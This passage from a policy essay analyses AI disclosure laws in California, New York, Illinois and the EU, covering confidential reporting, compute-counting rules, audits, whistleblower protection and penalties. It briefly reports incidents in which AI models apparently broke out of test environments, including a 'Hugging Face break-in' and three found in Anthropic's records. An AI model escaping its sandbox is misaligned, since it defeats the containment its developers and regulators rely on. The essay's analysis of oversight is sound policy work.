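A developer that would lose business by publishing a fact might lose nothing by giving it to an official in confidence. AI developers had already promised to share some information with governments when *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) set out a detailed plan, called "differential disclosure", for who should receive what. Under this plan, only governments would receive details of architecture, training data and compute. Test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards would also go to independent experts and other developers, but a developer would get them only if it contributed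 its own. Several co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, which had an interest in keeping its methods from competitors, though that doesn't make the idea bad.

California has adopted part of this approach by requiring confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) says the state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets and security, but must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*. New York and the EU also receive incident reports directly. But California doesn't ask for the compute figure, which Kolt and colleagues propose that developers send to the government, and it doesn't pass individual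 incident reports on to other developers.

Confidential filing removes most of the proprietary cost if the government can keep the report secret, but it doesn't remove the regulatory cost, because the regulator reads the report. In the example, a developer at 70 that volunteered its capability in confidence would avoid the proprietary cost of 8 but still bear the regulatory cost of 36, and it would gain nothing from buyers, who wouldn't see the report. A voluntary confidential channel should therefore attract few developers that are over a line and not yet regulated. It is more useful to developers just below the line, which can prove their compute to the regulator without informing rivals.

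Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting developers from some of the legal liability that their reports might create. This would reduce the regulatory cost of reporting, but it wouldn't help a developer that mainly wants to avoid the duties themselves.

When reports are secret, customers can't compare models, researchers can't check the developer's conclusions, and voters can't tell whether the regulator is doing its job. In August, the chair of California's privacy committee didn't know whether anyone was complying with SB 53. Secrecy can also stop developers from learning from each other. Anthropic searched its test records and found three break-ins after OpenAI had publicly announced its own. If OpenAI had reported only to a state office, Anthropic might not have looked. Kolt and colleagues' plan would have dealt with this by sharing incident reports among developers, whereas California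 will publish only an annual, anonymized summary.

Confidentiality is easier to justify for a training recipe, which rivals could copy, than for an incident, which could help them avoid the same mistake.

### What developers volunteer once a report is compulsory

A compulsory report also affects what firms say voluntarily. *The Nature of the Interaction between Mandatory and Voluntary Disclosures* (Einhorn, 2005) showed that the two have to be studied together. In its model, a firm may have two related pieces of information, one that it must report and one that it can withhold. The contents of the compulsory report change what the audience infers when the firm withholds the other piece.

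The declaration of being above or below the line is an example. Suppose developers have to make it in public. Buyers then know that a model is over 60 even if its developer proves nothing more. If the developers between 60 and a cutoff c withhold their exact capability, buyers pay (60 + c)/2 for their models. A developer at the cutoff does equally well by paying 8 to prove its capability:

c − 8 = (60 + c)/2, which gives c = 76.

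Developers with capability between 60 and 76 withhold the exact figure when the declaration is public, but would publish it if the declaration were confidential. The public record already keeps buyers from mistaking them for weak developers, so proving their exact capability is worth less to them. If the law made developers state publicly whether they were between 60 and 80 or above 80, even more would withhold the exact figure.

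| What developers must report | Who withholds the exact figure | Share of all developers |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the line, in confidence | Below 16 | 16% |
| Side of the line, in public | Below 16, and from 60 to 76 | 32% |
| Side of the line and band, in public | Below 16, from 60 to 76, and from 80 to 96 | 48% |

Public reporting still has an advantage that the table leaves out, which is that it gives everyone a minimum of information even if they don't treat silence as bad news. Confidential reporting informs the public only if buyers make that inference, and in the laboratory many people didn't.

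Requiring some companies to report can also lead others to publish less. Breuer, Hombach and Müller (2021), in *When you talk, I remain silent*, studied German private companies near the size limit above which they must publish much fuller accounts. They measured how much each company published for every click its filings received, and used the filings of much larger companies to estimate what it would have published voluntarily. Companies just above the limit published about 65 per cent more than this estimate, and those just below published about 35 per cent less. The gap was wider in industries where companies' performance moved together, which supports the researchers' explanation that small companies publish less because lenders and others can learn about them from their larger peers' reports.

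This is a reason to doubt the earlier prediction that developers just below a line will be especially open. If companies over 10^26 operations tell the public what such models can do, customers may ask fewer questions of a company at 9×10^25. However, an AI developer that fears an inspection has more to gain from disclosure than the German companies just below the limit did, because those companies had little reason to prove they were below it.

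Stricter enforcement can have a similar effect. In Franke and Simons' model, it forces more of the worst firms to disclose, which raises the average value of the firms that stay silent. Some good firms then stop disclosing voluntarily. Fewer firms disclose in total, although market prices become more accurate on average.

A compulsory report can add to voluntary disclosure or replace it, depending partly on why firms were silent. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2021), in *Disclosing to informed traders*, found that compulsory reporting can encourage firms to volunteer more when disclosure costs them a lot or when investors don't know whether managers have information. It tends to replace voluntary disclosure when disclosure costs little and managers almost certainly know the facts. Outsiders can't be sure that a developer has evaluation results, so by this reasoning a compulsory report might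 encourage it to volunteer more of them. But the effect depends on investors who trade the company's shares on their own information, so it should be weaker for a private developer.

### The burden on small developers

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz objects that disclosure duties favour large companies. Writing for the firm in *AI Model Facts*, Perault argues that penalties for inaccurate reports make compliance expensive, because a company has to be sure it has made no mistakes. A large developer has lawyers and policy staff for this, while a startup may have to take people away from its product. Different rules in each state would make the problem worse, and markets could end up with fewer competitors.

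Ball and Ramakrishnan propose a spending threshold high enough to exempt small companies, which also lets regulators concentrate on the developers that matter most. California and New York similarly use a revenue test, though California's lighter duties still apply to a small company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

But a company that can pay for such a model isn't very small. If compliance cost $1 million, it would add 0.7 per cent to the cost of a $140 million training run. The objection is stronger for a threshold of 10^25, which Anthropic has recommended for large developers. A run of that size would cost about $14 million, so the same compliance cost would add 7 per cent. A lower compute threshold therefore needs a size test or lighter duties for the smallest developers it covers.

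An exemption can even give small companies an advantage. Breuer and colleagues point out that unregulated firms benefit from what their regulated competitors publish, while the regulated firms bear the cost of revealing it. A reliable disclosure duty for developers above a regulatory line would also mean that those below it don't have to prove how much compute they used in order to avoid suspicion.

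Perault proposes a short fact sheet for every new base model instead. It could include the release date, the languages the model supports, the date its training data ends and its scores on standard benchmarks. This would be easy to produce, but developers already publish most of it. The list leaves out training compute, dangerous capabilities and unreleased models, so the fact sheet would reveal little of the information developers withhold.

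Perault also argues that many proposed duties violate the right to free speech. In a case about children's safety online, a federal appeals court held that the US Constitution limits what the government can make companies disclose, even when only the government sees the report. If that reasoning applies to AI, keeping reports confidential won't protect a disclosure law from challenge. Perault accepts that the government has more freedom to require companies to disclose facts that are uncontroversial and easy to provide. A statement that a model used less than 10^26 operations fits that description better than a prediction of catastrophic risk does, so a duty to declare such facts may be easier to defend in court than a duty to assess danger.

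## Making developers test and making their reports reliable

A disclosure duty with a good trigger and a suitable audience still produces little information if the developer hasn't run the tests, has left half its compute out of the count, or doesn't file at all. The rest of a law's design deals with these problems.

### Why a duty to report assessments can discourage them

California, New York and Illinois require large developers to send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. None of the three laws specifies what the assessment must contain. Arnold and Llerena point out that this kind of reporting requirement gives a company a reason to skip risk assessments or make them less rigorous.

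Suppose a thorough assessment costs $200,000 and has a 20 per cent chance of finding a serious problem, and reporting the problem leads to questions and delays that cost $5 million. The thorough assessment then has an expected cost of $1.2 million. A quick check that costs $20,000 and has a 2 per cent chance of finding the problem has an expected cost of $120,000, and not testing at all costs nothing.

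The thorough assessment would cost $180,000 more than the quick one without the duty to report, but it costs $1.08 million more with the duty, six times as much. The duty therefore gives a developer a financial reason to choose the quick assessment, though it may still pay for the thorough one because it wants to fix a dangerous flaw before anyone is hurt.

A minimum standard requires the developer to run the thorough assessment whatever it expects to find, so it can't legally save money by skipping the assessment or running a less thorough one. But the fine for skipping it must be large enough to deter the developer. A missing report is easy to notice, but California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would be less than the $1.2 million the developer saves here.

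### Minimum tests and regular reports

A minimum standard has to cover testing effort as well as subject matter. If a rule required only "a cyber evaluation", a developer could comply by running a test with a token budget too small to show what the model can do. The rule could instead require scores at several token budgets, which AISI recommends publishing.

European law comes closest to requiring tests. Article 55 of the EU AI Act makes providers of systemic-risk models evaluate them with standardized, state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 names four risks signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. A signatory therefore can't plausibly say it never looked into biological weapons.

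The usual objection to requiring specific tests is that they go out of date. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) favours mandatory transparency as a starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This is a good argument against writing benchmarks into a statute, but a weaker one against naming the risks there and letting a regulator update the tests. New York's office can already add reporting and publication requirements by regulation, although that power doesn't clearly let it order a test.

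If a report is due when a model is released, the developer has to finish its assessment just when it most wants to launch, and it never has to report on models it doesn't release. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's view that periodic reports avoid this rush. Periodic reports can also expose missing tests. If a developer must list every quarter which tests it ran on each model over the line, it has to write "none" where it ran none, so outsiders don't have to guess whether it has a result.

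The state laws only partly do this, because a developer that made no assessment has nothing to summarize. California also lets a developer replace the usual three-month schedule with another reasonable one as long as it informs the state, whereas New York's office has to agree to the change.

AI can change a lot in three months. The unreleased models that Anthropic disclosed in December dated from August, September and November, so a report at the end of September would have missed the strongest of them. Developers need to report incidents faster, and Arnold and Llerena suggest that they send a short notice first and a full report once they have dealt with the problem. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies submit some information in anonymous, combined form, so that a company doesn't suffer for testing thoroughly. But a regulator can't easily check a report without knowing which company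 it describes.

### What counts as training compute

A duty triggered by a compute threshold needs a rule for which compute counts. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting nearly all the compute a developer uses to create a model, including compute that doesn't directly train the final version.

DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for DeepSeek-V3. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose output DeepSeek used to improve V3. If a law accepted this kind of accounting, developers could move compute into activities that didn't count.

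The table shows how much the rule can matter for a hypothetical model and a regulatory threshold of 10^26 FLOP. All figures are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Work | Amount used | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| First training stage | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Work repeated after crashes | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Abandoned versions | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
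| Stronger "teacher" model | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| Generating synthetic training data | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Tests for national security risks | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **14.0** | **7.5** | **13.5** |

The model is a quarter below the line under the narrow rule and a third above it under the broader one. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends something close to the narrow rule, but Casper and colleagues think such a rule would create loopholes. California's law counts the original training run and later modifications but doesn't mention teacher models or synthetic data, so this developer could reasonably conclude that the law doesn't cover it.

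The broad rule deliberately excludes the safety tests. If they counted, a developer at 9.8×10^25 FLOP would cross the line by running them and could stay below it by testing less. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, but they would make the developer justify each exemption, because much of what companies call safety work also makes the model more capable.

They would also exempt models and datasets that a developer downloads for free, since the amount of compute that went into them may be unknown. A company could abuse this by openly releasing its own half-finished model and then building on it as if it were someone else's. To prevent that, regulators could still count anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so.

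The broad rule is harder to evade but also harder to apply. Suppose a laboratory spends 10^26 FLOP on experiments that help it build five models. If it divides the total equally, each model gets 2×10^25 FLOP, but if it assigns everything to the first model, the other four get none. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity will remain, and want developers to file an itemized account with their estimates and exemptions. An auditor can dispute one entry in the account much more easily than an unexplained total.

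They also recommend a separate threshold for cost. Human-written data is expensive but uses no compute, while machine-generated data is cheap but uses a lot of compute, so a developer that avoids one threshold may cross the other.

Adopting the broad counting rule without moving the line would put more models over it. Anthropic says most of its 2026 models used less than 10^26 FLOP. That might not be true under the broad rule, because the company says it uses a lot of compute for experiments and synthetic data.

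### What a small chance of discovery can do

Reports are more reliable if the regulator has another way to learn the facts. In the earlier example with three outcomes, proving a model's capability cost 8, and regulation cost another 36 for developers at or above the line of 60. The regulator knew only what developers disclosed. Suppose instead that, after buyers have set their price, the regulator finds out about a silent developer at or above the line with probability p and imposes the same cost of 36.

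A silent developer over the line now expects to pay 36p. The extra regulatory cost of speaking, R, is therefore 36 − 36p, or 36(1 − p). Developers from 60 up to s + 8 + R stay silent, where s is still what buyers pay for a silent developer's model. Setting s equal to the average capability of all the silent developers gives

s² − 60s + 1768 − (8 + R)²/2 = 0.

When R is 36, this is the earlier equation, with solutions at 20 and 40. It has a solution only if (8 + R)² is at least 1736, which means that R must be at least about 33.7. The equilibria with silence over the line therefore disappear when

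36(1 − p) < 33.7, or p > 6.5 per cent.

A regulator that finds one in 15 silent developers would be enough to get them all to disclose, because most of the pressure comes from buyers. The small risk of discovery leads the strongest silent developers to disclose. Buyers then pay less for models from developers that stay silent, so those developers gain by disclosing too.

A fine for silence lowers the figure further. If a developer pays a fine F on top of the 36 when the regulator discovers its silence, the condition becomes p > 2.33 / (36 + F).

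| Fine for silence | Chance of discovery needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6.5% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 72 | 2.2% |
| 144 | 1.3% |

These percentages are low because a regulatory cost of 36 is only slightly above the level at which silence becomes possible. If regulation cost 50, the regulator would have to find a third of the silent developers if there were no fine, or about 16 per cent if the fine were 50. The example also assumes that every developer over the line faces the same risk of being found, but in practice a regulator would have most trouble proving that a model is over the line when it is only slightly over.

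Being found out would hurt the developer less if the regulator's finding became public before buyers paid, because buyers would learn that the model was strong and pay more for it.

The most serious limit is that buyers usually know something about a model's capability already. If their own tests show that it is between 55 and 65, the developer gains at most 10 by proving the exact level, or 2 after paying for the proof. Even a developer at 65 would then disclose only if disclosing cost less than 2 more than staying silent, which requires a 94 per cent chance of discovery. With a 10 per cent chance, the fine would have to exceed 304, more than eight times the cost of regulation. For training compute, the case where buyers have some prior knowledge is probably the more realistic one.

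Buyers don't see a confidential report, so they give the developer no reason to file one. The developer pays 36 if it reports and expects to pay p × (36 + F) if it doesn't, where p is the chance of discovery and F is the fine. If p is 10 per cent, the fine must be more than 324 to make reporting the less expensive choice.

If complying would cost a large developer $1 million and California could impose a single fine of $1 million, the state would have to catch half of the silent developers to make silence unprofitable. New York and Illinois can fine up to $3 million for a repeated violation, which would lower that share to a quarter. A European provider with €10 billion in turnover could be fined €300 million, so about a 3 per cent chance of being caught would be enough even if compliance cost €10 million.

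### Reporting duties in other fields

Regulators can also encourage companies to report their own violations. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) works out the theory. Suppose inspectors catch 10 per cent of violators and fine each $1 million, so a violator expects to pay $100,000. If it can instead report itself and pay $99,000, it will. Companies have almost as much reason as before to obey the law, and inspectors can concentrate on those that haven't reported.

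The discount for confessing has to be larger when violators are less likely to be caught. A regulator that catches only one violator in a thousand would have to charge those who confess less than $1,000, which wouldn't deter anyone. An AI developer that admits to being over a line also takes on the duties it was avoiding, so it may need a larger discount than a company that admits to something it has already stopped doing.

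The US Environmental Protection Agency has run a programme of this kind since the 1990s. A company that promptly reports and corrects its own violation can avoid all of the punitive part of the fine, or 75 per cent if it found the violation by chance. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that regulators then inspected these companies less, and that the companies' compliance and environmental performance improved, so the lighter treatment seems to have been justified. The result doesn't show how the companies that never reported behaved.

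Short and Toffel's earlier *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced inspections or other enforcement. This fits the calculation above, in which developers volunteer information because someone might find it anyway.

A legal duty to report can fail when nobody enforces it, as has happened with clinical trials. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to publish results on a government website within a year of completion. In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020), DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had reported results on time for only 1,722 (41 per cent) and had reported none for 1,523 (36 per cent). The Food and Drug Administration could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day, but it had never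 done so.

Compliance varied with who ran the trial. The odds of compliance were about three times as high for companies as for universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. They were about 12 times as high for organizations that ran many trials as for those that ran few. This is somewhat encouraging for AI, because AI laws mainly cover large companies that will file repeatedly. But those sponsors also had experience with a regulator that can refuse to approve their drugs, and no American state has that power over AI models.

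DeVito and colleagues could count the missing results only because sponsors must register a trial before they run it. AI developers don't have to register their tests in advance, so nobody could do the same study of them. A register of planned tests for dangerous capabilities would let outsiders see which results were overdue. However, the record of clinical trial reporting suggests that exposure alone wouldn't make developers publish them.

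New York has taken a small step in this direction. The State Senate's text of the RAISE Act requires the state to publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, so a journalist or competitor will be able to notice a missing name. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 per cent of revenue for any company the duty covers.

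### Annual audits

Before Illinois passed its law, the law firm Akerman pointed out that neither California nor New York has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own safety framework. The advocacy group ARI had warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without outside verification, California might enforce its law only in fairly egregious cases. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, the Midas Project couldn't see OpenAI's internal tests.

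The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires annual audits from 2028. The auditor must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer or charge a fee that depends on the result. The audit report must explain any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days.

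The auditor might have settled some of the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex by examining OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But the law requires the auditor to judge whether the company followed its own framework, and a company with a vague framework would pass easily. The developer may also forbid the auditor from copying or removing documents, and the state receives only the redacted report.

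The audit makes the reports of openly regulated developers more reliable, but it does almost nothing to raise p for a company that hides that it is over the line. Only a large frontier developer has to hire an auditor, and a company that claims to have used 9×10^25 FLOP won't hire one. To raise p for such companies, the state would need to check the compute records of companies that claim to be below the line, at least a few of them at random each year.

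Developers will also choose their own auditors, which can make audits less reliable. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. Auditors systematically reported readings just below the legal limit when the true emissions were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution. Illinois forbids fees that depend on the result, but an auditor that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient.

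Instead of requiring an annual audit, the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers therefore don't choose their examiners, but this approach depends on the Commission having enough staff and money.

### Employees who know

An employee may be the only person who can tell a regulator that a filing is wrong. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a description of training data is extremely hard to verify from the trained model alone. They expect that some checks will have to start with complaints from data workers or vendors who know that a company's account is inaccurate.

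Even a small chance that any one person speaks up can add up. If 50 employees know a model's true compute figure, and each has a 0.2 per cent chance of reporting a false one, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 9.5 per cent.

That is more than the 6.5 per cent needed in the main example. If fear of dismissal halves each person's chance, the combined chance falls to 4.9 per cent, which isn't enough. Real chances aren't independent, because colleagues influence each other, but the example shows why protecting employees might matter as much as raising the fine.

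California's SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. An engineer who runs the computing cluster probably knows more about training compute than anyone on the safety team, but may not be a covered employee.

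"Illusion" seems too strong, because SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower protections in place, according to AGORA's copy of the law. The engineer could still rely on those protections to report that the company had broken SB 53. The clearer gap is for an employee outside the safety team who sees a danger that doesn't break any law. SB 53 also doesn't protect employees who go to the press, as some at OpenAI did over the German wiki.

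The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York depend on the state's general law. Illinois uses the same narrow definition of a covered employee as California, but according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also amends the state's Whistleblower Act to forbid retaliation for good-faith reports that a company has violated the AI law. The EU AI Act relies on the EU's whistleblower directive, which also covers contractors, former employees and job applicants. This is the widest protection of the four laws, and it extends to many of the outside data workers who concern Shen and colleagues.

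### Incident reports and penalties

The table compares the main provisions. For Illinois it also draws on Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum tests | None | None | None | Evaluation required |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 | Commission may evaluate a model |
| Protected staff | Safety staff, plus general law | General law only | Safety staff, plus others who report violations | Workers, contractors, former staff |
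| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover |

The faster deadlines in New York and Illinois help only if an event counts as an incident, and both states use the narrow definition that excluded the Hugging Face break-in from California's law. Arnold and Llerena would require a report whenever someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one, even if nobody is hurt. They would also require reports of events that are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or expose a security failure. I think this is the most useful change a state could make to its incident rules, because developers would no longer have to decide, before reporting an event, whether it showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

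The reports also need more detail. The state laws require the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. After the Hugging Face break-in, officials would have wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, how long OpenAI took to notice and whether it had seen earlier warnings. OpenAI eventually answered some of these questions, but SB 53 wouldn't have required those answers even if the incident had been reportable.

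State officials can't always pass on what they learn. California's law expressly allows the state to share incident reports with the federal government but doesn't give the same permission for summaries of internal-use risks. New York's law allows the state to share both. The summaries are more likely than incident reports to provide early warnings about unreleased models, and a state office may not have the expertise to act on them alone.

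The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a November report on putting SB 53 into practice, recommends that California strengthen the network of organizations that can evaluate models and assess developers, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The recommendation on incidents addresses the clearest failure so far. The one on automated research concerns models that a company may use only internally, where the duty to report "any assessment" is easiest to avoid.

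More evaluators would make minimum tests and audits practical, but they wouldn't catch a company that hides its compute, so California would also need inspectors with access to training records. Finding independent people for either job may be difficult. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined the state office that receives developers' reports, another has joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.
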